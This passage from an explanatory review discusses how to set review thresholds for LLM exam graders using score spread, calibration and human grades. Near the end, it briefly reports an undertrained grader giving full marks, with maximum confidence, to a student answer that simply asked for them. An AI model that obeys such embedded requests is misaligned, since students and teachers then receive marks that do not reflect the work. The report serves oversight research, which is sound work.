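The choice of human grader can also change a model's measured accuracy. On one of Iyer and colleagues' questions, GPT-4's average score exactly matched the first grader's score on 155 of 275 answers and the second grader's on 179. The same GPT-4 scores therefore had an error rate of 44% against the first grader and 35% against the second.

Human judgments are more consistent for short factual answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people judged whether 400 short answers matched a reference answer. Their kappa was 0.95 overall and 0.85 on HotpotQA, one of the five datasets. The paper attributes the lower agreement on HotpotQA to ambiguous reference answers. More consistent human judgments may be another reason why disagreement between LLM outputs looks like a better warning of errors in question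 answering than in grading.

### How reference noise affects the measured performance of a flag

When a reference grade is wrong, a trial can count a correct machine grade as an error or an incorrect one as correct. Both mistakes make the two groups more alike. If the reference mistakes are unrelated to the flag,

$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (q_1 - q_0)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

Here $q_1$ is the share of grades labelled as errors in the trial that are truly wrong, and $q_0$ is the share of grades labelled as correct that are truly wrong. If the reference is perfect, $q_1 = 1$ and $q_0 = 0$, so the two AUROCs are equal. Any noise in the reference moves the measured AUROC towards 0.5, whether the flag uses variance, entropy or a model's stated confidence.

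The effect could be large in the trials described earlier. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues counted about 26% of yes/no verdicts as wrong and measured an AUROC of about 0.56 for agreement among five runs. The table shows what this result would mean for 1,000 verdicts at two hypothetical levels of reference noise.

| | Reference wrong on 10% of answers | Reference wrong on 20% of answers |
|---|---|---|
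| Verdicts that are truly wrong | 200 | 100 |
| Verdicts counted as errors | 260 | 260 |
| Truly wrong verdicts among these | 180 | 80 |
| True AUROC if the measured value is 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

With 10% noise the flag is still weak, but with 20% it is considerably better than it looked. A second, independent set of human labels would help show which noise level is closer to the truth.

The formula does not hold if humans disagree on the same answers as the model's runs, and reference noise can then make a flag look better than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers have two defensible grades, and the model's runs split between those grades on exactly these answers. The model's final grade will differ from a randomly chosen human's on about 50 of them. On 90 of the other 900 answers, the model gives the same wrong grade in every run. Flagging every answer on which the runs disagree appears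 to catch 50 of 140 errors, with an AUROC of 0.65, but it flags only defensible grades and misses all 90 real errors.

Using more human graders reduces the noise. When Nakamura and colleagues replaced single human labels with the majority label of three people, agreement between models and humans rose by an average of 0.08 in alpha. But a majority vote can overrule a defensible minority, such as the strict Thai examiner. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts graded 65 answers independently, and the researchers then reconciled every disagreement. This can correct slips, but when both grades are defensible, reconciling them still means choosing one. Chen and Wan avoided that choice by accepting a machine grade that matched either human's.

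### Finding disputes and finding errors

The strongest reason to use spread is to improve a rubric. Nakamura and colleagues recommend having people review the texts on which models disagree, because these are more likely than random texts to reveal gaps in the rules. An exam board could use flagged answers in the same way. If it decided how many marks to deduct for a missing citation, the decision would apply to every answer missing one, including unflagged answers.

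Spread is less useful for correcting individual marks, since a disputed answer may have no error to correct. If a system had sent the Thai candidate's 5.5 to one of the three examiners, the new mark would have been 1, 7 or 8, depending on the examiner. A second examiner would at least reveal the dispute, but would double the work on flagged answers.

Iyer and colleagues propose automating grading when the model's entropy and human disagreement are both low, and requiring review when both are high. Their rule needs two human grades for every answer, so it suits a pilot study better than an exam where the model is meant to save marking time.

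In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters disagreed on most criteria for economics answers but agreed more on overall performance. A system that flags every disputed criterion could therefore send many answers for human review when their overall mark is not in serious doubt.

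## Why a threshold set on one exam or model may fail on another

Whether a human should check a grade depends on what the check costs and what an uncorrected error costs. If a grade is wrong with probability $P$, leaving it alone has an expected cost of $P \times L$, where $L$ is the cost of an uncorrected error. Checking it costs $C$ whether or not it is wrong. Assuming that the reviewer always finds the error, a review is worthwhile when

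$$P > \frac{C}{L}$$

Two schools with the same grader could be right to use different thresholds if an uncorrected error does more harm at one than at the other. Suppose a review takes two minutes. If an error on a weekly quiz does as much harm as losing ten minutes, a teacher should review any grade with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If an error on a final exam does as much harm as losing 200 minutes, the limit drops to 1%.

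Spread affects the decision by changing $P$. If $\pi$ is the share of all grades that are wrong and $s$ is the spread of one answer's scores, Bayes' rule gives the odds of an error:

$$\frac{P(\text{error}\mid s)}{P(\text{correct}\mid s)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(s\mid \text{error})}{P(s\mid \text{correct})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more common that spread is among wrong grades than among right ones. A harder exam can raise $\pi$, and a new model can change both $\pi$ and the likelihood ratio. In either case, the same spread then corresponds to a different chance of error.

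### The same flag at two error rates

Take a flag that catches 40% of errors and also flags 3.3% of correct grades. For 1,000 answers:

| | 25% of grades wrong | 5% of grades wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 100 | 20 |
| Correct grades flagged | 25 | 31 |
| Share of flagged grades that are wrong | 80% | 39% |
| Errors left unflagged | 150 | 30 |
| Share of unflagged grades that are wrong | 17% | 3% |

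The flag is useful only if $C/L$ lies between the error rates for unflagged and flagged grades. If a review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%, the teacher should read every answer on the first exam and only the flagged ones on the second. If it is worthwhile only above 50%, the teacher should read the flagged answers on the first exam and none on the second.

The error rate also affects where the threshold should be. The middle column of the table gives the chance of error in Chen and Wan's physics study for each number of dissenting runs. The other columns show how these chances would change at other error rates if the likelihood ratios stayed the same:

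| Runs that differ from the majority | 5% of grades wrong | 13% wrong (as measured) | 35% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| One | 12% | 28% | 58% |
| Two or more | 17% | 36% | 67% |

If $C/L$ is 15%, the teacher should review answers with at least two dissenting runs on the easiest exam, answers with any dissent on the middle one, and every answer on the hardest. The measured percentages are based on only a few errors, and the likelihood ratios would probably change too.

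### Four models on the same answers

In *Grade Guard*, Dadu, Singh and Banerjee (2025) looked for the best threshold for each of four models. They used short answers from an introductory computer science course, which two people had marked from 0 to 5. Each model scored every answer ten times, and the mean was the final grade. The warning value was the standard deviation of the ten scores divided by 10, so a threshold of 0.03 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

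They first chose the sampling temperature at which each model's scores were closest to the human marks. To set the cut-off, they combined the error of the accepted grades and the share of answers sent to a human into a single loss, with equal weights. They then used the point where the loss curve changed its bend. Their published counts cover 2,420 answers and allow a comparison of the flags:

| | Solar Pro | Solar Mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
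|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best temperature | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Best cut-off, in points | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Answers flagged | 335 | 979 | 4 | 21 |
| Grades more than one point off | 478 | 602 | 755 | 803 |
| Of these, flagged | 164 | 384 | 2 | 15 |
| Unflagged grades more than one point off | 15% | 15% | 31% | 33% |

The two models with the most large errors had the fewest flags. About 90% of their large errors were in the same direction, which suggests that these models consistently grade too harshly or too leniently, a problem that the spread between repeated scores cannot show. The two Solar models' large errors were split more evenly between the two directions, and the flags caught 34% and 64% of them.

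A second method, which chose the cut-off that minimized a slightly different loss, gave 0.9 points for both Solar Mini and Gemini, so the two models can be compared at the same threshold. That cut-off flagged 196 of Solar Mini's grades and 24 of Gemini's, and caught 16% of Solar Mini's large errors but only 2% of Gemini's. For GPT-4o mini, the second method raised the cut-off from 0.8 to 1.3 points on the same answers, so the best threshold also depended on the loss used to choose it.

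Dadu and colleagues report that their system reduced the typical error for all four models, including by 4% for Gemini. Four flags could not have produced that reduction, even if each had removed the largest possible error, so most of it must come from averaging the ten scores.

The thresholds may also be poorly suited to an ordinary class. Dadu and colleagues set them using a sample of one answer from each of five score bands for every question, where possible. Weak answers were therefore probably more common in the sample than in the class, and the error rate may have differed too. The full set used to test the thresholds included the sampled answers.

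### What else moves the threshold

Other experiments point to several more reasons why a threshold may not transfer:

| What changes | Why the threshold may move | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Severity can change without a change in spread | Sunkavalli found that average essay marks fell by 133 points out of 1,000 between two Claude versions |
| Question | The error rate changes, and so can the link between spread and error | Chen and Wan's error rates ranged from 8% to 17% across three physics questions |
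| Marking scale | Standard deviation and range grow with the size of the scale | Multiplying every score by 20 also multiplies both by 20 |
| Number of runs | The range tends to widen with more runs | For normally distributed scores, the expected range is about a third wider with ten runs than with five |
| Temperature | Less random sampling usually produces less spread | A lower temperature would remove most of the spread in some of Sunkavalli's models |

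Dividing the spread between scores by the length of the scale, or by the range expected for the number of runs, can correct for purely arithmetic effects, but not for a model that has become harsher or a question on which the model always makes the same mistake.

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues advise setting thresholds relative to the values each model produces, because confidence values cluster near the top of the scale. For example, a school could review the 10% of grades with the lowest confidence. This makes the workload predictable, but the share of errors that go unreviewed still depends on the exam. Votes from five runs also allow few possible thresholds. Across the models in that study, 4.5% of verdicts had a 3–2 split and 6.1% had a 4–1 split, so a school could review either 4.5% or 10.5% of all verdicts. To review more, it would have to choose among unanimous ones.

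### Models that repeat more of their scores

Flagging answers whose scores vary between runs may catch a smaller share of errors when the model is more accurate. Suppose a model makes 150 errors in 1,000 grades, of which 100 vary between runs and 50 are the same every time. Flagging every answer with any variation would catch 100 of the 150 errors, or 67%. If a newer model makes only 20 varying errors but the same 50 repeated ones, the flag would catch 20 of 70, or 29%.

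This pattern is an inference from separate findings. No study cited here has followed a grader through successive versions and measured how many errors were caught by flags based on score spread. The closest evidence from grading comes from Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, where agreement among five runs was slightly worse at ranking errors for large models than for small ones. Those models also differed in family and sampling settings.

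*Too Consistent to Detect* found that repeated errors in question answering persist in larger models, and that disagreement between answers was almost no help in finding them. When all 15 sampled answers repeated the error, the entropy of their meanings had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. The values for repeated errors are low partly by definition, because an error that never varies has almost no entropy.

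A grader could still improve in a way that removes its repeated errors, for example by reading handwriting better or following the rubric more closely. Flags based on score spread would then catch few errors because the grader would make few.

### Setting a threshold with local human grades

An obvious solution is to set a separate threshold for each exam. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to do this with a statistical guarantee. Its LLM judges chose the better of two texts, and a judgment counted as correct if it matched the preference of most human annotators, or of the sole annotator if there was only one.

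Their confidence measure is related to spread. The judge makes the same choice several times, each time after reading a different set of example preferences, and the software averages the resulting probabilities. Confidence is low when these simulated annotators disagree. The procedure for choosing a threshold would also work with other measures, including agreement between ordinary runs:

1. Humans label a calibration set. Jung and colleagues used 500 comparisons in their two main tests.
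2. Starting with a very strict threshold, the software takes the calibration cases whose confidence is high enough and counts how often the judge disagreed with the human label.
3. It calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, using the exact binomial distribution. The bound is the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still occur with probability $\delta$, which Jung and colleagues set at 10%.
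4. If the bound is no higher than the target rate $\alpha$, the software lowers the threshold and repeats the test. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

With a target disagreement rate of 10% and 100 accepted calibration cases, the threshold passes if the judge disagreed with humans on at most five. Six is too many, because a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would have six or fewer disagreements 12% of the time. Even if the judge never disagrees with humans, at least 22 accepted cases are needed.

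The order of the tests matters because trying many thresholds and keeping the most attractive one would favour lucky results. Here the software can only choose a bad threshold if it first passes the earliest bad one in the sequence, which happens with a probability of at most $\delta$. The result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set,

$$P(\text{judge agrees with human} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \hat\lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

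where $\hat\lambda$ is the chosen threshold.

Jung and colleagues tested this on comparisons of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test sets. They used three judges in sequence, from the cheapest to GPT-4, and passed a case on when a judge was not confident enough. The accepted judgments met the target in 90.8% of the divisions and covered 55.7% of the cases. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration set, with no safety margin, it met the target on the test set in only 47.5% of the divisions. A school that picks the threshold that worked on its pilot data should expect a similar problem.

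*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) similarly sets an uncertainty threshold on human-labelled data. When the judge is uncertain, the system searches the web for evidence and tries again. If the judge is still uncertain, the system leaves the case to a human.

#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee assumes that calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from the same population. A school can come close to this by waiting until students have sat the exam, choosing answers at random for humans to grade, and applying the resulting threshold to the rest. Last year's answers do not meet this assumption if the questions, the rubric or the students have changed. The guarantee also does not carry over to a new model version, because the old version made the errors counted in the calibration set.

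The guarantee also applies to the average error rate over all accepted grades, so the rate on a single question can be much higher. Suppose an exam has ten questions, each with 100 accepted grades. If 4% of grades are wrong on each of nine questions and 60% are wrong on the tenth, the overall error rate is 9.6%, which meets a 10% target. Students who answered the tenth question well could still lose most of its marks.

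Local calibration takes human work as well. Suppose 3% of a grader's unflagged grades are wrong and the school wants to be confident that the rate is below 5%. If humans check 200 unflagged grades, the threshold passes if they find at most five errors. They will find six or more about 56% of the time, and the school will then reject a threshold that was good enough. The organizers of a national exam can check many more grades, but in a class of 60 students, a human may have to grade most of the answers first.

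### When the exam or the model changes

Jung and colleagues divided a collection of chatbot conversations so that no chatbot evaluated in the calibration set appeared in the test set. The procedure still met its target more than 90% of the time, but at a target of 85% agreement it covered 55% of cases, compared with 63% without this separation. This is encouraging for a school whose next class writes in a slightly different style. It is weaker evidence about a new rubric or a new grading model, because the judges and the task stayed the same.

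Larger changes caused more failures in *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested small models that chose from fixed lists of options, for example to identify a customer's intent. The researchers set thresholds for an error rate of at most 10%, then changed the topic, the mix of correct labels or the list of options. When they used the highest option probability to measure confidence, the error rate exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 of 27 tests, depending on the model. When they used a score that combined several warning signals, it exceeded 10% in 3 to 5. They used a 90% confidence level, so about three failures in 27 would be normal even without a change. Saeed and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible for changes the system has not seen.

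They also found an easy way to detect one of these changes, a shift in how common each label is. A statistical test compared the mix of labels that the model assigned in each group of 50 cases with the usual mix. It detected 95–99% of these shifts, which tests based on confidence missed. A school could similarly compare the distribution of machine grades with last year's. A difference would be a reason to recheck the threshold, although it would not show whether the students, the questions or the grader had changed.

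A threshold can also become less reliable when the judge has more options to choose from. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extended Jung and colleagues' task from two texts to as many as 20. They compared pairs of thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement with humans. For one judge, this happened in 14% of pairs when there were five texts and 34% when there were 20. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence was unrelated to agreement. Narrowing the choice to a shortlist first nearly removed the problem. A 20-point exam question may behave differently, because its marks are points on a scale rather than competing texts. Even so, a threshold developed on yes/no criteria needs retesting before a school applies it to total scores.

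#### One grader across three datasets

In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) studied local calibration in grading. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on marked answers and took its confidence from the probability of each possible grade, so the results do not directly test the spread between repeated scores. They then used a calibration set to rescale the probabilities, dividing the logarithm of each by a number $T$ and converting the results back into probabilities. $T$ plays the same mathematical role as sampling temperature, but here it changes only the confidence, not the predicted grade.

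The best $T$ was 0.337 for a university data mining course, 1.170 for school science and 1.816 for engineering. Suppose there are two possible grades and the model gives one a raw probability of 70%. The data mining setting turns this into a confidence of 93%, and the engineering setting turns it into 61%. With a fixed threshold of 80%, the data mining system would accept the grade, but the engineering system would send it to a teacher.

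Raikote and colleagues report in their summary that the system automatically graded 35–65% of answers at expert level, which they define as a weighted kappa of at least 0.80. Their detailed results reach that level in two cases, with 35% and 45% of answers accepted. The 35% case is the data mining course, where kappa was 0.88 on the accepted answers, of which there were only about 46, and 0.54 on the rest.

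Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 on one batch of the engineering data cut the share of answers the system accepted from 90% to 45% and raised kappa from 0.67 to 0.84. On school science, kappa among accepted answers was 0.76, 0.41 and 0.72 in three consecutive batches, even though the system learned from corrections and recalibrated between batches. Raikote and colleagues attribute the drop to a temporary change in the data.

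#### A new edition of the same course

*CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, applied the method to the spring 2025 exam of the data mining course. Calibrating the model on earlier editions made it overconfident on the new exam, so a threshold based on the old confidence values would have let too many errors through. The group therefore adapted and recalibrated the model with answers from the new exam.

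They fixed the threshold at 0.50 before testing it on 180 answers. The system sent 29 to the teacher, and these included 9 of the 12 grades that were at least two marks off. With so few errors, the 95% interval for the share caught runs from 43% to 95%. Results at other thresholds show what each additional review would gain:

| Change in threshold | Additional reviews | Additional large errors found | Large errors per review |
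|---|---|---|---|
| From no reviews to 0.45 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| From 0.45 to 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| From 0.50 to 0.60 | 24 | 2 | 8% |
| From 0.60 to reviewing everything | 127 | 1 | 0.8% |

Teachers can compare the last column directly with $C/L$. A teacher who thinks a review is worthwhile when the chance of a large error is above 20% should stop at 0.45, while one whose limit is 5% should continue to 0.60.

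This success required human grades for 796 of the exam's 976 answers, with 657 used to adapt the model and 139 to calibrate and validate it. If a teacher had to grade those 796 first, the system would reduce the teacher's reading by only 151 answers, or 15% of the exam. Raikote and colleagues intend the teacher to grade a small batch, but they do not report how well the system would work with fewer than 796 graded answers.

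Students may also change their behaviour once they know how an exam is graded. In one of the group's tests, a version of the grader with too little training on the course gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that simply asked for them. A threshold calibrated on honest answers would not have accounted for this.

### Estimating the grader's bias

Human grades can do more than set a threshold. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, use them to estimate how a grader's scores differ systematically from human ones. Their statistical model treats each score as the visible result of an underlying quality value. In a version for exams, that value could be

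$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{question}} + \beta_{\text{grader, question}}$$

The second term measures how generous a grader is on average, the third measures how easy the question is, and the last measures whether a grader is unusually harsh or generous on that question. A set of estimated cut-points converts $\phi$ into a mark, so the marks need not be equally spaced. The analysis also gives a range of plausible values for each term, which shows whether there are enough human grades to support a conclusion.

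An example from Dubois and colleagues shows why agreement statistics alone are not enough. Human graders gave consistently higher scores than automated ones, which made Krippendorff's alpha negative, a value that looks like severe disagreement. Agreement was much higher after they removed the average difference between graders. Their examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure the bias of any real grader.

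In the *Grade Guard* study, GPT-4o mini's large errors were mostly in one direction. For a grader like this, estimating the bias would probably help more than adjusting the spread threshold. A school could first correct for the grader's average severity and then see which errors remained. It would need human grades for each question to estimate question-specific bias, and it would have to recheck the correction after every model update.

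### Three claims about thresholds

Researchers and schools may mean different things when they say that there is no stable threshold.

There is strong evidence that no single threshold works everywhere. In *Grade Guard*, the same threshold caught 16% of one model's large errors and 2% of another's on the same answers. Even with a perfectly calibrated measure, schools would need different thresholds, because errors matter more on some exams than on others.

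A threshold set on one assignment can still work on later ones. Korthals and colleagues set their certainty threshold on one programming assignment, and reviewing the flagged work still improved grades on the next four, in the same course and with the same graders and models. In the data mining course, however, calibration from earlier years did not carry over to a new exam. A school can therefore start from an old threshold, but it needs a fresh sample of human grades, including some for unflagged work, to know whether the threshold still works.

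Flagged grades were wrong more often than unflagged ones in most of the trials, so thresholds are generally of some use. But for a particular grader and target, there may be no useful threshold. In Deng and colleagues' two-label test, 19% of even the unanimous grades were wrong, so no agreement threshold could have brought the error rate down to 5%. A school could have discovered this through local calibration before releasing any grades, but it would then have needed a better grader, a different warning signal or a human to read every answer.
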